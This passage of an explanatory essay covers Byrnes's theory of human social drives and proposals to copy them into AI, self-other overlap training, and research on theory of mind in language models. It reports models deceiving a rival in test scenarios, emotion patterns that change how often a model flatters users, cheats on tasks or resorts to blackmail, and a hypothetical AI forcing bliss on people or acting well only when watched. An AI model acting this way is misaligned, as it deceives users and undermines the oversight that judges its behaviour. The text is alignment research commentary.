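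Byrnes's simpler 2022 account relied on the overlap between the concepts "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched", which would make a person wince slightly at either. The later version explains why the brain doesn't learn to separate the two.

It also explains how Ana can distinguish Ben's feelings from the effect he has on her. Byrnes imagines having a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor in his brain, trained on what he sees and hears, learns that meeting Zoe is stressful for him. Another, trained on concepts of bodily feeling, responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. The Steering Subsystem can receive both signals at once.

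### Friend or enemy, and how much is at stake

The Steering Subsystem still has to turn this information into a motive. Byrnes proposes a circuit that produces compassion towards friends and spite towards enemies. He draws it as a diagram, but a simplified version fits in a short formula:

Reward = N × F × S × P

N is 1 when the person signal is on and 0 when it is off. F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. S measures how much seems to be at stake, which the brain tracks through a brief jump in physical arousal. P is the pleasure that the other person seems to feel, and it is negative for displeasure. Suppose that Ana sees four people who are equally unhappy:

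| Who is unhappy | N | F | S | P | Reward to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.24 |
| Her boss, whom she likes as much as Ben | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| A rival | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.15 |
| Someone she doesn't think of as a person | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

F resembles ρ in Ullman and colleagues' helping model, but it multiplies the other person's feelings rather than their success in getting what they want. Byrnes does not say in detail how the brain sets F, but he suggests people become friends partly because good things happen around them. He also thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which a simple product leaves out.

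If Ana were rewarded only when she saw Ben looking happy, she might learn to want the sight of a happy face. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why he thinks people end up with broader desires. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, Ana would soon learn to feel better by closing her eyes. Closing them doesn't help, because her predictors also respond to the belief that a spider is near. Similarly, the belief that Ben is unhappy is unpleasant even when he is out of sight. When a reward arrives, her brain attaches value to the concepts active just before it, and she comes to want his happiness for its own sake.

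The circuit responds to how Ben seems to Ana, so it can't correct her mistakes about him. Byrnes also suggests that people by default expect others to feel as they would themselves. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he describes an eight-year-old who begs an uninterested adult to watch him win a video game, then beams with gratitude when the adult gives in. Similarly, if Ana loves singing, she might come to believe that Ben loves karaoke.

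### Why feelings, but not thoughts

Ana can also imagine what Ben sees or believes, but on this account her innate drives cannot respond to that directly. Suppose she works out that Ben is looking at a saxophone. Her Steering Subsystem cannot use this information, because it has no signal for saxophones. It does have its own signals for arousal, pain, temperature and so on, so it can react when a predictor's output indicates one of them.

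If Byrnes is right, evolution could have made Ana care directly about whether Ben is in pain, but not about whether he knows that the party starts at eight. She would have to learn to care about that, perhaps from seeing how annoyed people are when they arrive at the wrong time. A machine with a copy of the circuit would also have to learn most goals about beliefs.

### The wish to be liked

The same circuit may explain why Ana also wants Ben to like her, without a separate detector for being liked. Innate detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face her or says "hey". Ben is usually thinking about Ana when he does these things, so her circuit is most active when his feelings are likely to be about her. She therefore learns to want him to feel good when he thinks of her.

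Byrnes expects the balance to differ between people. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, would probably care more about being liked and less about other people's happiness in general. He predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to fit this pattern, but he hasn't checked. A study could test this by comparing measures of arousal with people's willingness to help when nobody will find out.

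*Social drives 2* extends the idea to seeking credit, following norms and feeling proud. Ana finds it slightly rewarding just to imagine Ben's approval, so she doesn't have to wait for it. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine others' approval thousands of times a day. One reader objected that a wish for approval can't explain why people first began to punish norm-breakers, since punishing would win approval only once others recognised it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that anger over ordinary conflicts could have started the pattern. People would then have learned to infer a person's values from such anger, and begun to display it for approval.

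### How well supported is the account?

Byrnes is very confident about the division between learning and steering, and fairly confident about the brief simulations of other people's feelings. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and oversimplified at best. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises the division as a remarkable synthesis, but this praise is not evidence for the circuit. Nobody has identified the neurons for the person signal or for friend and enemy. Byrnes suggests starting with the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its outputs go, and studying those places one by one.

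The theory is also still changing. Byrnes once thought that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's praise can matter a lot to someone who only mildly likes the boss. In June 2026, he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on admiration, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

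Byrnes cites two studies of rats as evidence that other animals have flexible motives to help. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited a companion. In the other, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with. Byrnes acknowledges that his mechanism isn't needed to explain either result. Rats might simply find other rats' happy squeaks rewarding, which would require only a sound detector. The full circuit would predict that rats also make flexible plans to hurt rats they dislike, but he found no evidence either way.

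Children also start helping others early. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 22 of 24 children aged 18 months helped an adult at least once, for example by handing back something he had dropped and could not reach. An innate concern for others would explain this, but so would a wish to join in or to see an interrupted action finished.

The evidence that younger infants prefer helpers has become much weaker. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape struggling up a hill, a second shape that pushed it up and a third that pushed it down. Given a choice between the last two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. A later replication by the ManyBabies project analysed 567 infants from 37 laboratories, and about 49% chose the helper, which is what chance would produce. Infants may still understand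 helping, but this experiment no longer gives much reason to think they are born preferring those who help.

In her theory of "adopted utility calculus" (2022), Lindsey Powell proposes that infants understand a social bond as one person taking on another's goals and needs, much as the helper does in the formula with ρ. She argues that this explains how infants reason about helping, imitation and social groups without an innate moral sense or preference for people like themselves.

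Powell and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Her theory is about how infants recognise that one person cares about another, and his is about where the caring comes from. But the theories also give feelings different roles. In Powell's, a helper who has adopted the goals of the man in hospital has a reason to water his garden even if the man never hears about it. Byrnes's circuit provides that reason only indirectly, through what the helper imagines or has learned about the man's feelings.

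### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if engineers copied these drives into a machine. He imagines a future system that learns much as the cortex does and has a place in its code for a reward function. The circuit would give such a system four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the system |
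|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward, which makes the system want the person to be happy | Approval Reward, which makes it want the person to think well of it |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward, which makes it want the person to suffer | Provocation Reward, which makes it want to pick fights |

Byrnes would leave out the two rewards in the bottom row, most simply by keeping F positive for everyone. He thinks sympathy for the victims is enough to make a machine stand up to bullies, so it doesn't need spite. But the brain's predictors learn to recognise a feeling in others by first learning from the person's own feelings. A machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people, so it might need a little spite, at least during training.

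### Too much happiness

A powerful system with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximize pleasure. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replacing humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The formula above has no term for the cause of someone's pleasure, so pleasure from drugged punch would count as much as pleasure from a good party.

People feel a mild version of this pull. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. He thinks we usually don't because Approval Reward, which makes us want others to think well of us and take pride in respecting people's choices, is stronger. He hopes a machine with both rewards would show the same restraint.

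The outcome depends on how strong the two rewards are. Byrnes argues that very strong sympathy would lead to forced bliss and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some setting in between should be useful without overriding everything else. He admits that the argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

A weight on sympathy that is safe at first might become unsafe as the system grows more powerful. Suppose that leaving people to live normally gives a system 10 units of sympathy and 5 of approval, while forcing bliss on them gives 100 units of sympathy but loses 50 of approval. If approval has a weight of 1 and sympathy a weight of s, the system prefers forced bliss when 100s − 50 is greater than 10s + 5, which happens when s is above about 0.61. A weight of 0.3 therefore seems safe. But if the system becomes able to produce 1,000 units of sympathy through forced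 bliss for the same loss of approval, the limit falls to about 0.06, and a system with a weight of 0.3 now prefers forced bliss. To prevent this, the system's reluctance would have to grow with its power, or the system would have to rule out some actions whatever they achieved.

### Approval when nobody can object

Wanting approval could also go wrong by itself, because a system that wants people to admire it could brainwash them into doing so. The risk of being caught and shamed helps keep people's behaviour decent, but a sufficiently capable system might not face that risk.

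Byrnes argues both sides of this in an imaginary dialogue. The pessimist thinks decency depends on real experiences of approval and shame, and points to what unchecked power does to people. The optimist replies that people also act out of pride in the kind of person they are. They may even care how a fictional character would judge them, and nobody can brainwash a fictional character. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system acquires them in the right way.

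Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine. They might do so because people they admire do, or they might have loved wine first and then come to admire others who share their interest. Byrnes distrusts the first route for a machine. If it learns from a particular person's approval, that approval is the only thing all its successes have in common, so it may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He prefers to give the system an innate dislike of confusion, hoping it will come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully.

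This second route relies on a mechanism that Byrnes says he doesn't fully understand even in people. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he wrote that he had strong concerns, but no proof, that Approval Reward would not work in such a machine.

### Which beings would it care about?

An AI system with a copied circuit could also care about too few or too many kinds of being. Most people are indifferent to bacteria, and a system that was as indifferent to humans could do terrible harm. A system that worried about teddy bears might use resources on them that people need.

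Whom a person cares about depends partly on innate detectors and partly on what that person learns. Faces and voices reliably trigger sympathy for family members, but people and cultures differ over whether to care about flies. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start caring about them after friends do. Engineers could train detectors for human faces and speech with existing methods, and Byrnes would tune them to people rather than animals. Animals' welfare would then depend on how much people want them to do well, and anyone who thinks animals matter in their own right will object.

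Detectors for faces and voices also miss people the system knows only through text or statistics. The predictors would have to extend the person signal to those people, as Ana's predictors do when she thinks about an absent friend. How far they extended it would depend on training.

The reward also gives the system a motive to care about fewer beings. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop that feeling. *Social drives 1* lists others, which correspond to terms in the formula. People can look away or stop seeing the sufferer as a person, which makes N zero. They can decide that he is an enemy, which reverses F, or that he is unimportant, which lowers S. They can also persuade themselves that he is fine, which raises P. Byrnes thinks people pay attention to suffering anyway partly because they want to see themselves, and be seen, as compassionate, and partly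 because anxiety holds their attention. Engineers who copied only sympathy would leave out both of these influences.

### Giving the machine labels

A person's brain reads other people's feelings by starting from that person's own. A machine could use the same method only if it had states of its own that resembled human emotions. Byrnes considers two alternatives. Engineers could let a system watch many videos of people, then search its world model for emotion concepts and label them. They could also build the concepts by hand, but he doubts this would work, because a concept is useful mostly because of its connections to everything else the system knows.

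Byrnes leans towards searching the finished network for concepts and labelling them. Engineers can do this directly, whereas evolution had to use an indirect method because genes cannot inspect a finished brain. The engineers would then have to decide whether to keep adjusting the system's reactions. If they stop, the reactions may not suit situations that nobody foresaw, but if they continue, the system may learn to want whatever triggers the adjustment signal. Byrnes has not settled this question, and he notes that nobody has a comprehensive model of human emotions to guide the labelling.

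The system would then have to use these concepts when it thinks about people, and receive rewards when it does. Videos could provide Sympathy Reward, but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't thinking about the system. For Approval Reward, it would need conversations in which people react to what it has done. Engineers could choose whose approval counts, which Byrnes thinks puts them in a better position than parents watching whom their teenagers admire.

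### Training a model to treat others like itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler idea on existing language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They trained the models to process text about someone else more like text about the models themselves. They drew on brain-imaging research showing that people who have made extreme sacrifices for others have unusually similar brain activity for their own distress and for someone else's. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's.

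The training used pairs of prompts. One said that the model was planning to steal an item and had to recommend a room to itself. The other said that Bob, a burglar, was planning to steal it and the model had to recommend a room to him. The researchers compared the model's internal activations for the two prompts at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between them. They did not reward the model for honest answers.

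In the main test scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. When Bob asks where it is, sending him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times and tested each trained version on 250 variations of the scenario. The table gives the share of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training |
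|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

On a general test of ability scored out of 10, the smallest model's score stayed about the same and the others fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The abstract of the paper's workshop version gives different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, so Mistral's starting rate may depend heavily on how it was tested.

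The effect partly carried over to new situations. In a story about escaping from a locked room, deception fell from about 99% to 59% for Mistral and to below 7% for the larger models. In a story about a treasure hunt, it fell to zero for the larger models but hardly changed for Mistral. After the training, the models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the models could identify where Bob thought it was with at least 95% accuracy.

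The main test can't distinguish an honest model from one that has only learned to name the room it would choose for itself. The training makes the model answer Bob as it would answer itself, and for itself it would choose the room with the expensive object. That is also the honest answer in this test, so both models would score equally well. A better test would include cases where the truthful answer for Bob differs from the model's own choice.

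Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that had information about which of two landmarks was the goal. A second agent lacked this information and tended to follow the first, which earned rewards for luring it to the wrong landmark. After overlap training, the first agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it could still earn those rewards. Measuring the overlap also distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones, with 94% accuracy over a few hundred episodes and 100% accuracy over a larger number.

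In this experiment, however, "self" meant that the other agent was out of sight, and "other" meant it was in view. Increasing the overlap taught the first agent to act as if it were alone. An agent that ignores its companion won't lead it into a trap, but won't help it either. The researchers added a second term to the training that kept the agent's movements close to its earlier ones, partly to preserve useful distinctions between itself and others.

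The overlap also might not last. Byrnes argues that desires persist only if they keep predicting reward, so if deceiving Bob is rewarded, further training should teach a model to distinguish Bob's interests from its own again. In his account of the brain, the predictor avoids this because it doesn't learn while its output reflects someone else's feelings. A supporter of overlap training agreed that the brain probably has some special protection like this and that researchers should look for it. The simulated agent kept its overlap while the researchers were still training for it, so we don't know what would happen once they stopped. The researchers also haven't tested the method on models trained to hide their intentions.

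Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that a later version could bring together a system's representations of its own preferences and its user's. The danger for Ana's assistant is that this would blend their tastes as well as how much their wishes matter. Ben dreads karaoke, but an assistant that cared about his evening as if it were its own could still book a karaoke machine if it assumed he shared its tastes.

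## Do present language models already have the concepts such a goal needs?

Byrnes's labelling proposal and overlap training both start from a system that already has concepts of what other people feel and believe. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people's feelings and beliefs, in novels, court reports and advice columns. If they have learned from these what it is for Ben to enjoy a party, Ana may be able to give an assistant her goal just by stating it.

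Whether she can depends on three abilities that people often confuse: answering questions about minds, representing minds internally, and using those representations without being asked. For example, an assistant could answer every question about Ben's feelings correctly and still book the karaoke machine if it doesn't consider his feelings when making the booking.

### Answering questions about minds

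The first dispute about this was over false-belief tests. Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 newly written ones, and GPT-4 solved 75% of them, roughly the level of a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tasks that removed the false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task that originally used a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to account for how this changed what the person holding it would believe. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them at understanding irony.

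The stronger models are now good at answering simple questions about what someone knows. For a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested models for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate what others know because you know it yourself. GPT-5 was nearly perfect, while the older GPT-4o was inconsistent. People have this bias, so an assistant without it still has to expect it in Ana, who may think a hint about the party was obvious to Ben when it wasn't.

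### From what someone knows to what they will do

Models do much worse when they have to use a belief to predict an action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

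| Model | Knows what Mary is aware of | Predicts what she does | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15.3% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must be making a consistent mistake. It judges Mary's purchase of mouldy crisps unreasonable, as if she knew, like the reader, that they were mouldy. The question's wording may partly explain this, since "reasonable" can also describe how a purchase turned out. But it doesn't explain the errors about what she will do next. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake.

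Gu and colleagues then put each model's own answer about awareness into the prompt before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging them. GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% at predicting actions and 42.2% at judging them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least, could draw most of the right conclusions when the relevant fact was in the prompt, but had not applied that fact without the reminder.

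In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) repeated the test on small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their actions correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised this to 63.2%, and a little extra training on solved examples raised it to 69.7%. When they put solved examples in the prompt instead, the model's accuracy at predicting actions rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on judgements fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

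The size of the gap also depends on how researchers run the test. For the same model and stories, Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on actions and 54.6% on judgements. Their judgement score is close to chance, while the one Saxena and colleagues found is well below it. Both teams found a large gap between awareness and action, but a ten-point difference between two models from different papers is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

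Results from real conversations are more mixed. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracts from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. In one task, models read an extract and chose the best description of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt, knew or trusted. In another, they saw only a list of these mental states and chose which of four continuations followed from it.

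GPT-5 scored between 93% and 95% on the first task and between 15% and 17% on the second, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 97% on the first and between 80% and 87% on the second. When the researchers gave Gemini's reasoning to a much weaker model, Mistral 24B, with references to the answer options masked, Mistral's score rose from about 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. So in early 2026, one leading language model could do the second task and another could not.

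The second task is also rather artificial. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations to resemble the right one, and the researchers kept only about half of the items after human checks. A professional counsellor answered all 20 sample items correctly, but an expert who co-wrote the paper got 80%, the same as Gemini. When the wrong continuations came from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%. GPT-5's poor result on the harder version therefore reflects trouble telling similar replies apart. Ana's assistant will sometimes need to do this, for example to tell whether Ben's "you really shouldn't have" is delight or a complaint.

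### Adapting to a partner

In all these tests, the model observes people without interacting with them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that such tests don't measure whether a model adapts its behaviour to the person it is dealing with, which matters most in practice. We assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues show that a language model can make the prediction without using it.

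In one example, Llama-2-70B Chat played rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random gives up an average of 1 point per round compared with one who always wins. The model correctly predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves. It would have given up 0.119 points per round if it had played the best reply to its predictions, but it gave up 0.857, which is not much better than playing at random. A simple program that kept count of what had worked gave up 0.083.

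These models are several generations old, and a current one probably wouldn't lose at this game. But the distinction has lasted, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "knowing-doing gap". It matters for Ana because her assistant has to predict that Ben will leave early if there is karaoke and then plan a different evening.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated house. Several agents have to move objects or open and close things, but each can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. An agent might need to work out that its partner cannot see the fridge, and use a message to tell it that the door is open. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent what the others know. They kept only tasks that the agents could complete when everyone knew everything, so trouble handling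 objects should not explain the failures.

In the headline result, none of seven leading models succeeded in all three attempts on the hard tasks, although they answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. This exaggerates the gap because it compares success in all three attempts with an average over single attempts. The table uses averages for both.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
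|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The researchers generated the hard tasks using earlier failures as examples, which partly explains the low completion rates on those tasks. *EnactToM* is good evidence that these models coordinated unreliably. In a sample of failures that the researchers read, 93% involved problems such as withholding something a partner needed or wasting messages. The paper is weaker evidence that models in general know more about their partners than they can use.

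### Beliefs inside the network

A model could answer correctly by relying on cues in the wording, so researchers have also studied the activations inside models, which are long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a character in the text believes a given statement.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what was in the jug, and used the probes to try to decode whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. They could decode the truth from many parts of the network. Most parts contained nothing usable about Noor's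 belief, but probes on a group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy.

A model's answers may not depend on information that a probe can find in its activations. To check, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction associated with false statements that a character believes. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while a shift in a random direction changed nothing. Accuracy on stories in which the character had seen the swap fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain may have come from making the model more likely to answer as if people are mistaken. That can't explain the whole gain, because the share of stories the model got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%.

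Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They found that Llama-3-70B labels each character, object and drink by its place in the order, and stores the labels of a character and an object alongside the drink that goes with them. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find that the answer is the second drink, then looks back to find what that drink was.

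The best evidence for this comes from copying activations between stories. In the original story the answer was coffee, the second drink, and in another it was tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied activations from a late layer of the second story into the first, the model answered "tea". When they copied from somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the model had worked out only that it needed the first drink, which in the original story was beer. If the text says that Carla can see Bob, the model also retrieves what Bob did and adds it to what Carla knows. These findings explain how the model succeeds, since the researchers used only stories that it answered correctly.

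Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps beliefs apart from facts. If Anna believes that a red cup is blue, a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup itself. They found that the model stores the colour in one small part of its activations and uses another part, active when the question comes, to select whose version to report. Altering the first part changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so that part does not mark the colour as a belief. In their tests, models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably separate belief from reality, but models with 7 billion could.

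This could make grounding harder. If language models handle feelings the way they handle the colours of cups, Ben's happiness and Ana's belief that he is happy would share storage and differ only in how the model reads it out. A designer who found that storage and attached a reward to it could easily reward the wrong one. Steele and colleagues have only preliminary results on beliefs about beliefs, and what holds for cups may not hold for feelings.

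### Users and their feelings

An assistant needs a model of the people it talks to as well as of characters in stories. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that read a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, reports that the probes were about 80% accurate on real conversations and more accurate on artificial ones. The dashboard's designers could also change the estimate, for example to make the chatbot treat someone as an older adult, and see whether its advice changed. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of probing to 13 attributes in three small open models.

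High accuracy doesn't prove that a model has formed an impression of anyone. A teenager may write in a way that gives away their age, and a probe could pick this up from traces of the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with two other scores. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the same thing, and the ceiling is how well the whole input can predict it:

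Share recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.6, with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, it has recovered only a quarter of what the model could have worked out beyond the obvious. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same score would mean it had recovered about 83%. When Garg applied a floor of this kind to well-known studies of language models, wording alone predicted users' attributes almost as well as the probes did. The probe results therefore neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot had a model of its user. The experiments that change the chatbot's answers are better evidence.

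Age and education are easier targets than enjoyment. The closest work on feelings is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted what all the emotions had in common, which left a pattern for each one. These patterns responded to meaning as well as words. They appeared when a message implied a feeling without naming it, as when someone mentioned a daughter's first steps or an eviction notice. In a message about taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous altered which patterns were active.

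These patterns represent whatever emotion matters at that point in the text and don't track how any one person feels over time. The model can recover that information by looking back over the conversation, much as Llama-3-70B does to find Carla's drink. So it may well be able to work out that Ben is bored without having a lasting "Ben is bored" variable that a designer could find and connect to a reward. It may therefore be easier to refer to the concept in words than to point to it inside the network.

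### Stating the goal in ordinary language

Developers already give language models goals about other people's minds. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at the moment. It also asks Claude not to create false impressions and to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be honest, to avoid flattery and not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own. These goals concern how people fare, whether their beliefs are true, and how they came to hold them. Both companies rely on the model's grasp of words like "wellbeing" and "honest" rather than defining the goals in observable terms.

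Such texts can settle cases that a reward for smiles would get wrong. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. If Ben asked Claude whether Ana was planning something for Saturday, Claude could decline to discuss her plans, but it shouldn't tell him she had none. It could still help Ana plan the surprise.

Training has to turn a written goal into model behaviour. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model also uses those principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the reward model is trained on its choices. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of its rules and think them through before answering, and another model judges the results. In both methods, the reward depends on a judgement of whether an answer fits the written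 principles or rules.

The judge has access to a conversation and perhaps a record of what the assistant did, but not to Ben's evening. It can reward advice that a considerate person would give, which is much better than rewarding smiles. But like Ana when she rates a party, it can also reward something that only looks considerate. Developers who also train on users' ratings add an incentive to flatter.

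A general instruction does not guarantee that a model will think about people at the right moment. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish reasoning about minds when cued from doing so spontaneously. They imagine an AI shopping assistant whose user is buying expensive treats to celebrate a success at work. If its developer has primed it to consider budgets, it may lecture her about money and spoil the celebration. An assistant that considered, without being prompted, why she was buying the treats might not bring up money.

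*SimpleToM* includes a small test of this. Besides the specific reminder about what Mary knew, Gu and colleagues tried a general instruction to consider the mental state of everyone involved. The general instruction hardly helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at predicting actions rose from 67.0% to 68.9%, and GPT-4o's fell slightly. These models are old, and training a model on a principle may work much better than putting the principle in a prompt. Still, the result suggests that a model can be told to consider people's minds and fail to do so for a particular person.

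### Representing a feeling and caring about it

The case for optimism is that training a language model already achieves the hardest part, which is learning the right concepts. Hibbard needed engineers to train a recogniser for happiness, and Wentworth worried about matching a person's concepts to a machine's. A language model learns its concepts from people's own words, so "I want Ben to enjoy himself" may be enough to pick out the right one. That concept also includes conditions that earlier proposals left out. For example, people who read that somebody drugged the punch do not conclude that the party was a success, and learning this would help a model predict what people write. On this view, the remaining task is to get models to use the concept more reliably, and the effect of simple reminders suggests that this is achievable.

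Knowing what Ben feels is different from caring about it, however. A swindler also needs to know what people believe, want and will do next. An assistant that scored higher on *SimpleToM* or *DialToM* would be better at both pleasing Ben and deceiving him, and no test of understanding can show which it will do. Nguyen's survey cites experiments in which language models strategically deceived their users when put under pressure, and it counts better theory of mind as a risk for this reason.

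The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more relevant because it connects emotion concepts to choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style rating. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the pattern for "blissful" tended to score higher. Artificially adding that pattern while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. Other emotion patterns changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail.

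So these concepts influence what the model prefers and does, as well as helping it describe feelings. But a pattern that raises the rating of a good activity can also raise the rating of a bad one, and the researchers were adding emotions to the model's own reactions rather than changing its view of a user's. They also found that the pattern for "loving" was active just before the model replied to each of 12 emotional messages, including one from someone whose colleague had stolen the credit for their work. This is equally consistent with an assistant that cares about its users and with a model that is only preparing to write something sympathetic.

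A defender of the optimistic view can reply that the difference may not matter much. Developers train a model to play a particular character, and if it plays a considerate person consistently enough, it will treat Ben considerately. That is a reasonable expectation for situations like those in training. But good behaviour in front of a judge, like Ana's present in front of all the guests, reveals little about the motive. A character who only wanted its answers to pass inspection would earn the same rewards and might act differently where the judge can't see, which is where Ana most depends on her assistant.

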